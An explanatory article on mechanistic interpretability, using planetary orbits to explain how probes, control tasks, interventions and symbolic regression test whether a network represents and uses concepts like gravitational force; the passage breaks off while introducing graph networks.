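# Decoding a model's concepts and judging whether it understands them

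## What it means to decode a concept from a model

Decoding a concept from a model means translating information inside a trained neural network into something a person can read or test. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. The internal calculations of a network that has learned to predict the paths of planets may include a quantity that behaves like the pull of gravity, although no programmer put it there and nothing in the program is labeled "gravity". Researchers look for such quantities and try to express them as equations, sentences or predictions about new situations. They then have to decide whether the result shows that the network understands gravity.

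### Networks, layers and activations

A network turns one list of numbers into another. If it predicts orbits, the input might be a planet's recent positions and the output its next position. The network consists of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous layer's list. A layer is made up of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes a layer's calculation as σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the nonlinear function. The most common σ leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With this σ, a unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4 produces 1 − 3 + 4 =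 2. With a bias of 1, the total would be −1 and the unit would produce 0. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation.

The weights usually start random. During training, the program runs on many examples with known answers, measures how far its outputs are from those answers, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Reducing the error is the only goal, and nobody programs the network to calculate a distance or a force. Researchers then try the network on test data, which are examples not used in training.

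A concept can still end up in the activations, because computing it helps the model get the answers right. Usually no single unit holds it. For example, a layer might have two units, one that produces a planet's distance from the sun plus its speed and another that produces the distance minus the speed. Distance is in astronomical units (1 AU is the average distance from the earth to the sun), and speed is a multiple of the earth's. For a planet 4 AU out that moves at half the earth's speed, the activation is (4.5, 3.5). Half the sum of these numbers is the distance, 4, and half their difference is the speed, 0.5, so the pair carries both quantities exactly, although neither number is the distance or the speed. A representation, in this sense, is the way a network's activations carry information about something.

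Distance lies along one direction in the space of possible activations, and speed along another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also describe the concepts inside language models as directions, which emerge in training because they help the model predict the next word. One of their examples is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds both to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A layer can hold more such directions than it has units if the directions overlap to some degree, so examining units one by one reveals little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise holds that the carriers of representations are generally neither individual neurons nor sets of them.

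An early experiment, in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020), produced a concept from astronomy in this way. It was modelled on how physicists compress many observations into a few numbers and answer questions from those numbers alone. For an object moving at constant speed, for example, its starting position and speed are enough. The network, SciNet, had a similar bottleneck. It had to reduce the angles of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth to two numbers, and use those to predict the same angles at later dates. It was trained on 3,665 simulated weekly observations, with circular orbits. Although the data contained only angles seen from the earth, the two numbers were combinations of the angles of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun, which is Copernicus's viewpoint.

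The result is partly due to the design. The researchers allowed the two numbers to change only by a constant amount at each time step, as sun-centred angles do on circular orbits. They also recognised the angles by plotting the two numbers against them, which they could do because they already knew what to compare with.

### What decoding produces, and what an evaluator asks

A representation like SciNet's consists only of numbers. A researcher can translate it into an equation, ideally Newton's law for gravity, F = G m₁m₂ / r², or into text, such as a sentence saying that the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. The researcher can also use the network to make predictions on tasks outside its training, such as the length of the year on a planet of a heavier star, and compare them with what the concept implies. But a formula can fit the network's numbers without being the calculation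 the network performs, a fluent text can be false, and correct predictions can come from more than one internal calculation.

An evaluator should ask, in order, whether the concept is present in the model, whether the model uses it, and whether that amounts to understanding.

Researchers usually answer the first question with a probe, a small predictor trained to estimate a chosen quantity from activations. Its score is often R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In the two-unit layer above, a probe would score 1 for both distance and speed.

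The probe would score 1 for speed even if the network ignored speed. If the next layer just adds the two numbers, the speeds cancel, leaving twice the distance, and nothing later in the network depends on how fast the planet moves. A researcher can discover this by intervention, which means changing an activation to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Changing (4.5, 3.5) to (5, 3) doubles the speed that the probe reads, but the sum stays at 8, so everything computed from it stays the same. Changing the original activation to (5.5, 4.5) instead raises the distance to 5 and the sum to 10. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several disciplines use the word "representation", argues that information the network doesn't use may not deserve the name, since it has no role in producing behaviour.

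The philosopher Jacqueline Harding built this requirement into a definition in 2023. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases her, an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activation could misrepresent the property. For example, if the layer puts a planet at 5 AU when it is really at 4, and the predicted path is too wide, that misrepresentation explains the wrong prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Many researchers use "represent" more loosely, for any information that an activation carries, and treat whether the model uses that information as a separate question.

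The third question has no agreed test. A network could compute a force and use it, but only for orbits much like those in its training data. Most philosophical accounts of understanding require more than accurate prediction, but they differ on what else is needed.

### Two descriptions of one orbit

Planetary motion is a good test case for these questions because physicists know the right answer and have two quite different descriptions of the same orbits.

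Johannes Kepler worked out the older one in the early 1600s from Tycho Brahe's observations. Each planet moves on an ellipse, a closed curve around two points called foci, with the sun at one focus. The distances from any point on the curve to the two foci add up to the same total. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it comes closer. *Kepler's Laws of Planetary Motion*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, says Halley's comet comes within 0.586 AU of the sun and goes out to 35.0 AU. The comet must therefore move about 60 times faster at its nearest point than at its farthest.

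Kepler's third law links the size of an orbit to its period. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* gives it as p² = a³, where p is the period in years and a is half the long axis of the ellipse in AU. For a planet at 4 AU, a³ is 64, so the planet takes 8 years to complete an orbit. An astronomer can predict a planet's position without using force or mass, by fitting an ellipse to past observations and using the equal-areas rule to work out how far along it the planet will have moved.

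Newton's description starts from the state, the facts that fix what happens next: here the positions, velocities and masses of the sun and the planet. The calculation then runs in small steps:

1. Find the distance r between the sun and the planet.
2. Compute the force, F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and G is a constant of nature.
3. Divide by the planet's mass to get its acceleration towards the sun. The planet's own mass cancels and leaves GM / r², where M is the mass of the sun.
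4. Use the acceleration to update the velocity and the velocity to update the position, then go back to the first step.

At 2 AU the pull is (1/2)², or a quarter, of the pull on the same planet at 1 AU. The calculation produces an elliptical orbit without assuming one. A network that held the state and the rule linking it to the observed positions would have what researchers call a world model of the system.

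The two descriptions also agree on the timing. *Satellites and Kepler's Laws*, a section of an OpenStax physics textbook, derives Kepler's third law for a circular orbit by setting gravity equal to the force needed to keep the planet on its circle, GMm / r² = mv² / r, which gives v² = GM / r. Since the speed v is the circumference 2πr divided by the period T, T² = 4π²r³ / (GM). In the numbers below, the earth's values are set to 1.

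| Distance from the sun | Sun's pull | Speed | Period from Kepler (√a³) | Period from Newton (path length ÷ speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 AU | 1/4 | 0.71 | 2.83 years | 2.83 years |
| 4 AU | 1/16 | 0.5 | 8 years | 8 years |

The agreement extends beyond circles. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square Law* (Shi, 2026) gives geometric proofs in both directions. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at a focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, the force on the planet must be an inverse-square force towards the sun. Conversely, an inverse-square force produces an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. So for a single planet and a much heavier sun, no list of positions, however long or precise, can be evidence for one description over the other.

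### Why prediction alone is a weak test

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions give different periods if the sun's mass changes. Newton's formula for T² has the mass in the denominator, so a heavier star means a shorter year. A planet 1 AU from a star of two solar masses takes √(1/2), or about 0.71, years to complete an orbit. Kepler's p² = a³ doesn't include the mass, so it still gives one year. OpenStax's *Newton's Universal Law of Gravitation* does the calculation in reverse, from a period of 0.71 years to a star twice as heavy as the sun.

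The contrast is sharper if the sun's mass suddenly doubles while the earth is on a circular orbit at 1 AU. Kepler's laws give no reason to expect the orbit to change. In Newton's calculation, the sun's pull also doubles, so the earth is now too slow to stay on the circle. It falls into an ellipse that comes within a third of an AU of the sun, with a year of about 141 days.

Kepler's third law needs a different constant for each central body, and someone has to measure that constant before applying the law there. In OpenStax's figures, the constant r³/T² is about 3.35 × 10²⁴ km³ per year squared for the sun's planets and 3.19 × 10²¹ for Jupiter's moon Io. Newton's formula gives the constant in advance as GM / 4π², where M is the central body's mass. It also explains why the first figure is about 1,050 times the second, since the sun has about 1,050 times Jupiter's mass.

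A network whose only task is to continue orbits can therefore succeed by either method. Testing it on solar systems absent from its training data may not reveal which method it uses. If the input includes the first stretch of each orbit, that stretch already reflects the star's mass, and a good curve-fitter can continue the curve without working out the mass. Networks can score highly without using Newton's laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² above 0.9999 for a network that failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), ellipse-fitting networks predicted better over long stretches than force-computing ones.

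Prediction provides some evidence of what a network has learned. A network that cannot predict how an orbit continues has presumably learned neither description. Prediction can also help tell the two descriptions apart, because real planets pull on one another, which bends their paths slightly away from perfect ellipses. Astronomers have used those departures to locate unknown planets. On data precise enough to show them, Newton's description would predict the paths more accurately than ellipses would. The simulations of Vafa and colleagues leave these pulls out because they are so small.

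*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that Newton's mathematics strengthened the explanatory standing of an astronomical system even where rival models matched the observations about equally well. Part of what he added was a single law that covers both falling objects and orbits. The moon is 60 earth radii from the centre of the earth, so if gravity falls off with the square of the distance, the moon should accelerate towards the earth at 1/3,600 of the rate of a falling apple, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared, and it does. Kepler's laws give no way to work out the moon's acceleration from the apple's. A test meant to distinguish Newton's description from Kepler's has to include questions like this, on which the two give different answers or only one gives an answer.

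### The model's understanding and the reader's

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding *in* a language model, which concerns what the model's own calculations achieve, from understanding *with* one, which concerns what a person learns by using the model. The distinction matters for any network, and the two are easy to confuse, as the example of orbits shows.

A network might predict a planet's orbit only by fitting ellipses. Because its predictions are accurate, a researcher can calculate the planet's acceleration from successive predicted positions, plot it against distance and arrive at the inverse-square law. The equivalence that Shi proves guarantees that this will work. The researcher would have obtained a correct equation from the network's output, even though the network never computed a force. Similarly, an inverse-square force can be derived from Kepler's laws, but Kepler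 did not know about gravity.

Conversely, a network might compute forces accurately in a pattern of activations that no available probe or formula recovers. Researchers would learn nothing about gravity from it, but its calculations would be just as accurate.

Readers who know physics can also mistake their own knowledge for the model's. Given a decoded sentence about masses attracting each other, they tend to fill in the inverse square, the effect of a heavier sun and the link to falling apples, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to them. To credit the model, an evaluator has to distinguish the steps the network carried out from those the researcher added.

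## Finding a concept with a probe

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers h₁, h₂, … in one activation, plus a constant b: w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. For the two-unit layer that carried a planet's distance and speed, weights of ½ and ½ and a constant of 0 give the distance. In a real network, nobody knows the weights in advance, so a fitting procedure has to find them.

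### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To look for the sun's pull in a network that predicts orbits, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the trained network on many simulated orbits, leaving its own weights alone, and record one layer's activation at every time step.
2. Calculate the true pull at each time step from the simulation.
3. Hold out some of the orbits.
4. On the other orbits, find the probe weights that make the squared errors of the estimates add up to as little as possible.
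5. Apply the probe to the held-out orbits and calculate R².

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average. Suppose a probe for distance gives 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2 AU for three held-out planets at 1, 2 and 3 AU. The squared errors add up to 0.06 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97. R² is negative when the probe's estimates are worse than guessing the average for every planet.

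Holding out whole orbits matters because neighbouring steps on one orbit are nearly identical, so a probe tested on a step next to one from its training data could score well by memorising. Activations also often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a probe with as many weights as training examples can match every example exactly even if the activations are random.

### Force and ellipses in networks that predict orbits

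Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, represent orbits in Kepler's terms or Newton's. They began with the model from Vafa and colleagues, who had tested it on new tasks and found no consistent law of gravity. The model handles positions as a language model handles words. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that changes during training. The embeddings start out random, so at first nothing in them indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001.

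After the model had trained on 20 billion tokens (here, bin numbers), a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its embedding with an R² of about 0.86. Fitting 768 weights to 7,000 random embeddings would give about 0.11 by chance, so training had produced a map of space, but a coarse one. If all bins count equally, an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a coarse map cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces.

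That claim may be too strong. They grant that the embeddings could hold a better map in a form that a linear probe misses, and later layers could also improve on the embeddings. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replicated the experiment and fitted a linear probe for force to a deeper layer. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces on orbits outside the range of the training data.

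In smaller experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. The shortfall, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. The simpler remedy was to give the network its coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

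For this they simulated a new set of orbits around a sun fixed at the centre, in units where GM is 1. Half the long axis of each ellipse was between 0.5 and 2 units, and the eccentricity was between 0 (a circle) and 0.8 (a long, thin ellipse). Each orbit consisted of 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart. A circular orbit at distance 1 takes about 31 steps to complete. At first, networks trained on these numbers failed when continuing an orbit from their own predictions, because small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the networks then predicted better than ones that used bins.

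Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's mechanics two are enough, since the current and previous positions together give the velocity. The researchers used probes to look for the size of the force and its x and y components. They also looked for four numbers that describe the ellipse: half its long axis, half its short axis, and the two components of an arrow that points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach. For each quantity, they took the best score from any layer.

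| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer contexts steadily raised the ellipse scores and lowered the force scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks compute gravitational forces when the context is short and fit ellipses when it is long.

The researchers attribute the long-context networks' better predictions to noise in the positions. Training worked best with noise of 0.1 units per coordinate. At that level, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is typically wrong by 0.7 along each coordinate, while the planet's total speed at distance 1 is only 1. Fitting a curve to 100 noisy positions averages out most of the noise.

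In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests training networks on more varied systems to encourage them to learn Newton's description. These would include chaotic systems, which have no ellipses to fit. In a personal project, *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, Yang (2026) reused the probes at 100 positions and also found that ellipse parameters were easier to read than force, by 0.273 on average. The gap shrank to 0.115 when Yang added the output of a second network, built to represent interactions between pairs of bodies, to the transformer's inputs.

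### What a high score for force shows

A score of 0.999 means that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives the force almost exactly. This doesn't show that the network calculated the force to predict the orbit, because the force can also be a by-product of a correct prediction.

Let r(t) be the planet's position at time t, v its velocity and a its acceleration. Over a short time step Δt,

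r(t+Δt) ≈ r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt²

r(t−Δt) ≈ r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt²

Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt) ≈ aΔt².

The left side is a weighted sum of three positions, with weights 1, −2 and 1. An accurate network must produce the next position, r(t+Δt), and in a standard transformer the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers. If that layer also encodes the two most recent positions linearly, a linear probe can combine all three and divide by Δt² to get the acceleration, which equals the force for a planet of mass 1. The probe can do this whether the network found the next position from a force, an ellipse or a table of memorised orbits.

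For a planet on a circle at distance 1, the x-coordinate is 1 now and 0.98007 one step before and after. The formula gives (0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007) / 0.04, or −0.997, compared with the true value of −1.

The shortcut probably doesn't account for the whole score. On the smallest and most elongated of the simulated orbits, the planet comes within 0.1 units of the sun, where the pull is 100. A time step of 0.2 is far too coarse there, and the formula gives about 19. The shortcut also gives only the components of the force, but Liu and colleagues report high scores for the size of the force as well. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared components, which no weighted sum of the components can produce. Fitting a probe to just the last two positions and the network's own prediction would test the shortcut directly, by showing how close the score comes to 0.999. They report no baseline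 of this kind for force, and none from the raw inputs or an untrained network.

The lower force score at 100 positions is also hard to interpret. The shortcut needs very exact positions because it divides a small difference by 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in each of the three positions becomes an error of about 0.6 in the acceleration. A long-context network has less need to keep its last two positions exactly, since it has 98 others, which alone could lower its force score. Both kinds of network generally have enough information to determine the whole ellipse, because two positions a known time apart are enough when GM is fixed. Half the long axis, for example, is 1 / (2/r − v²/GM), where r is the planet's distance and v is its speed. The ellipse score of 0.9 at two positions therefore reflects the form of the representation, which a linear probe reads less well. The experiment does establish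 that context length changes which quantities are available in linear form.

Internò and colleagues derived a more general link between prediction and linear readability. For networks that predict the next state by adding a change to the current one, they bound the error of the best linear probe by a sum of three terms. These grow, respectively, with the network's prediction error, how sharply the target quantity curves as the state changes, and the time step. They take this as a reason to trust linear probes, which should fail when the network has not learned the dynamics. But the bound also implies that an accurate predictor will tend to make smooth physical quantities linearly readable whatever method it uses, so a high score is limited evidence about the method.

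### Probes that do the calculation themselves

Linear probes can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, so researchers also use flexible probes, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers. But a flexible probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

Suppose an activation contains only a planet's coordinates, x and y, with the sun at the origin. The sun's pull on planets at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) is 1, 1, ¼ and ¼. A linear probe cannot predict these differences, because any weight on x that raises the estimate for the planet at (1, 0) lowers it equally for the one at (−1, 0), and the same problem applies to y. Its best estimate is the average, 0.625, for every planet, which gives an R² of 0. A probe with enough hidden units can approximate 1/(x² + y²) as closely as the researcher likes, except very near the sun,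 and will score nearly 1. That probe would have computed the inverse-square law itself, using only the position from the network.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They also built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, randomly chosen tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

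| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large flexible probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. Cutting it to 10 hidden units hardly reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not consistently improve selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier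 to identify the individual word.

Control tasks can be a misleading measure of how selective a probe is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due entirely to the probe. A representation that clearly preserves each word's identity makes random tags easier for any probe to learn.

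For numerical targets, the usual control is to shuffle the true values. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares a probe's error with the average error of ten probes trained on shuffled values. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) shuffled physical quantities among videos and got a mean R² of −0.056, about chance level. Shuffling is a useful check on the procedure, but it is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's control. In their control, the same words appear in training and test sentences, so a probe can improve its score by memorising the words' tags, whereas memorising a shuffled number for one video doesn't help with a new one. A flexible probe that computes 1/r² itself, rather than reading it from the model, would easily pass the shuffling test.

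Shuffling outcomes within groups can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One control therefore shuffles the outcomes only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat it. The same control would suit the orbits of Liu and colleagues, which all start at the planet's closest approach, where the pull is strongest, so the step number alone carries some information about the force.

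Two baselines most directly guard against a probe that computes the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. In one, the researcher fits the same kind of probe to the raw inputs. When Internò and colleagues did this for force, the correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the network, so the network had made force easier to read than it was in the inputs. In the other, the researcher fits the probe to a network with the same design but random weights. *RigidBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics in generated videos, applies this baseline to the video generator Wan. An object's position was clearly easier to read from the trained network than from the random one at all but one of the noise levels tested, where it was almost as easy to read from the random network.

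### How the description of an Othello board changed the result

A probe's score can depend heavily on the wording of the question, as a well-known case from outside physics shows. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from the move lists of 20 million random games, which included no description of a board. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

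Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of tiles at the network's best layer. On the untrained network they were still wrong on about 26%, so they were not computing the board from the moves by themselves. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

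*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network and changed only the labels, classifying each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

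The labels "mine/yours" and "black/white" describe the same board, but a linear probe cannot convert one set into the other because the conversion requires multiplication. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's turn is −1, the product of the two numbers gives the disc's colour. Black discs are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), with product +1, and white discs are (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), with product −1. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the two numbers. Since the black pairs and the white pairs both average (0, 0), any weighted sum has the same average for black discs as for white ones.

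In both studies, editing the activations changed the network's moves to suit the altered board, which is stronger evidence than a probe score. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of language models, including larger and newer ones, and found evidence that they also learn the board.

A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The network may encode the same information in other terms, as it did with "mine" and "yours" when the first probes tested for colours. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this by probing for many related quantities, including r, r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³.

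### Motion and gravity in larger models

In an orbit simulation, the researcher knows which few quantities matter. Models trained on videos or fluid flows are harder to probe, and their representations of motion are less compact.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of models that learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. In simulated videos of a single moving ball, linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. To find out how widely the information about direction was spread, the researchers fitted a probe, removed the component of the activations along the probe's weights, and fitted another probe to what was left. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the score fell to chance,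 and up to 80 times near the output. Pushing activations along a single probe's weights hardly changed the direction that the probes decoded, but pushing along all the probes' weights together brought it to within half a degree of the target.

So a successful probe had found only one of dozens of places to read the same quantity. The models also did not seem to reuse direction the way a physics simulator would. The part of the activations that indicated whether a video was physically possible barely overlapped with the part that carried direction, even though both became readable at the same depth.

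Kneifl and colleagues used probes to look for the strength of gravity in three video generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos of a thrown object under gravity of varying strength, which nobody could determine from a single frame. A probe given one time slice of the compressed video that the models take as input reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, even with no noise added. A probe given the models' activations for the same slice reached 0.41 to 0.81, so the models had combined information from different moments. Probes scored better using a small disc around the object, covering 1–2% of the picture, than using the whole picture, so the information was concentrated there.

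They also tested their probes on changed scenes, such as ones with a can in place of a rolling ball or a different camera angle, after adjusting only the scale and offset of each probe's output. The median R² stayed high for CogVideoX (0.905, down from 0.977) and Wan (0.876, down from 0.981), but fell from 0.842 to 0.295 for Open-Sora. The gap between Open-Sora and the other two was much smaller on the original scenes. Kneifl and colleagues note that the probes measure physical states, not whether the law connecting those states holds in the model. All three models can still produce videos that break the laws of physics.

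Linear probes cannot recover some information about physics. On one set of videos, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that linear probes did poorly on every type of model, while flexible probes, especially ones that compare different moments, did much better. Comparing moments is a large part of working out motion, so such a result needs a comparison with an untrained model before we can attribute it to what the trained model learned.

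Every probe also requires the researcher to name the quantity in advance. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used a different method to study Walrus, a model that simulates many kinds of fluid and other continuous motion. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a long list of features. This method needs no target quantity, but someone has to interpret the features afterwards, and here there were more than 20,000. The researchers chose which to examine by ranking them with the help of enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. In flows where neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, some features played similar roles across simulations, but only intermittently. These features did not match the standard ways physicists break such a flow into parts. Walrus could be representing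 fluids in unfamiliar terms. The mismatch could also be an artefact of the method, since Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined a single layer of Walrus and a sparse autoencoder can split or blur what a layer contains.

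## Turning a representation into an equation

A probe can only detect a quantity that a researcher has already named. Symbolic regression needs less guidance. The researcher supplies variables and operations, and an algorithm searches combinations of them for a short formula that fits the data. The data can be measurements or numbers recorded inside a trained network. In the second case, the formula is a candidate description of what that part of the network computes. Scientists did this kind of search by hand long before computers. Cranmer's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) gives the example of Kepler, who found his third law by looking for patterns in Brahe's observations.

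### How the search works

Cranmer's program, PySR, stores each formula as a tree. For 1/(r × r), the top of the tree is a division with two branches, one for the 1 and one for a multiplication, which in turn has a branch for each r. The length of a formula is normally the number of nodes in its tree, here five. The search runs as follows:

1. Create many short random formulas, by default 40 separate populations of 1,000.
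2. Draw 12 formulas at random from a population and rank them by error, with a penalty for lengths that are already common. Pick the best one with a probability of 90%, or else move on to the next best, and so on.
3. Copy the chosen formula and change the copy at random, for example by swapping an operation, altering a constant or deleting a branch. Occasionally, take two formulas and exchange branches between them.
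4. Put the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population.
5. After many such rounds, simplify the formulas algebraically and adjust their constants to fit the data as closely as possible.
6. Copy some of the best formulas from one population to another, and return to step 2.

As it searches, the program keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length. The useful ones lie on the Pareto frontier, which *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as the set of formulas for which no other formula is both shorter and more accurate.

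Suppose a researcher measures the sun's pull at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 AU and gets 1.02, 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. These values follow the inverse-square law apart from small measurement errors. A search might turn up these candidates:

| Formula for the pull | Length | Average error | Drop in log error per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.232 | – |
| 0.48 / r | 3 | 0.139 | 0.26 |
| 1.02 / (r × r) | 5 | 0.00524 | 1.64 |
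| 1.021 / (r × r) − 0.001 | 7 | 0.00495 | 0.03 |

The last formula has the lowest error, but its extra constant fits only the measurement noise. PySR usually chooses the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added node, which here is the inverse-square law.

The rule favors simple formulas, and the user decides what counts as simple. Cranmer argues that the best measure of length is the one that matches the user's own sense of a readable formula, so PySR lets users add operations and set how much each adds to a formula's length. A user who added "inverse square" as a single operation would cut the third formula to four nodes.

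The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that PySR reaches its limits when there are many inputs or the right formula is complicated. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers first have to represent the concept with only a few.

### Squeezing the concept into a few numbers

One way is to build a network with a narrow bottleneck, as Iten and colleagues did with SciNet. Researchers call the numbers in such a bottleneck latent values. Besides the solar system, SciNet's test cases included a simulated pendulum that gradually slows down. One latent value came to hold the pendulum's frequency and another the strength of the damping, while an unneeded one stayed at zero. The width of the bottleneck can also show how many quantities are needed to describe a system. When SciNet predicted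 measurements on one quantum bit, the error fell until the network had two latent values. For a pair of quantum bits, it fell until the network had six. Physicists need the same numbers of quantities to describe these systems.

SciNet's training included a penalty that pushed the latent values to be statistically independent. This penalty separates physical quantities only if they also vary independently in the training data. For the solar system, the researchers relied instead on the rule that the latent values change by a constant amount at each time step. They suggested using symbolic regression to get formulas in future work.

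Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, dropped the rule of constant change. They assumed only that the latent values obey some differential equation, which is an equation for how fast a quantity changes. One small network calculated the rates of change, and a standard numerical method turned those rates into later values. For gravity, they simulated 1,000 paths around a heavy central body, with starting distances r₀ between 1 and 3. The starting motion was always at right angles to the line between the bodies. From r₀ alone, the network had to predict the distance r at 100 moments. In the researchers' units, the true equation is

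d²r/dt² = r₀²/r³ − 1/r².

The first term comes from the planet's sideways motion and the second is the pull of gravity.

Two latent values were enough, and each was close to a weighted sum of r and its rate of change, dr/dt, plus a constant, with a relative error of about 1%. The rates of change that the small network calculated matched the true equation to about 3%. But the researchers got these figures by fitting r, dr/dt and the known law to the network's numbers, so they confirmed an equation they already had. The test was also limited because r₀ fixes the whole path, so the 1,000 points at any moment lie along a single curve and most combinations of distance and speed never occur.

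### Messages that turn out to be forces

A graph network has a structure much closer to Newton's mechanics. For every pair of bodies, a small network called the message function turns their properties into a short list of numbers, the message. The program adds up the messages arriving at each body, and a second small network uses the total and the body's own properties to predict its acceleration. Messages therefore play the role of forces, which also act between pairs and add up.

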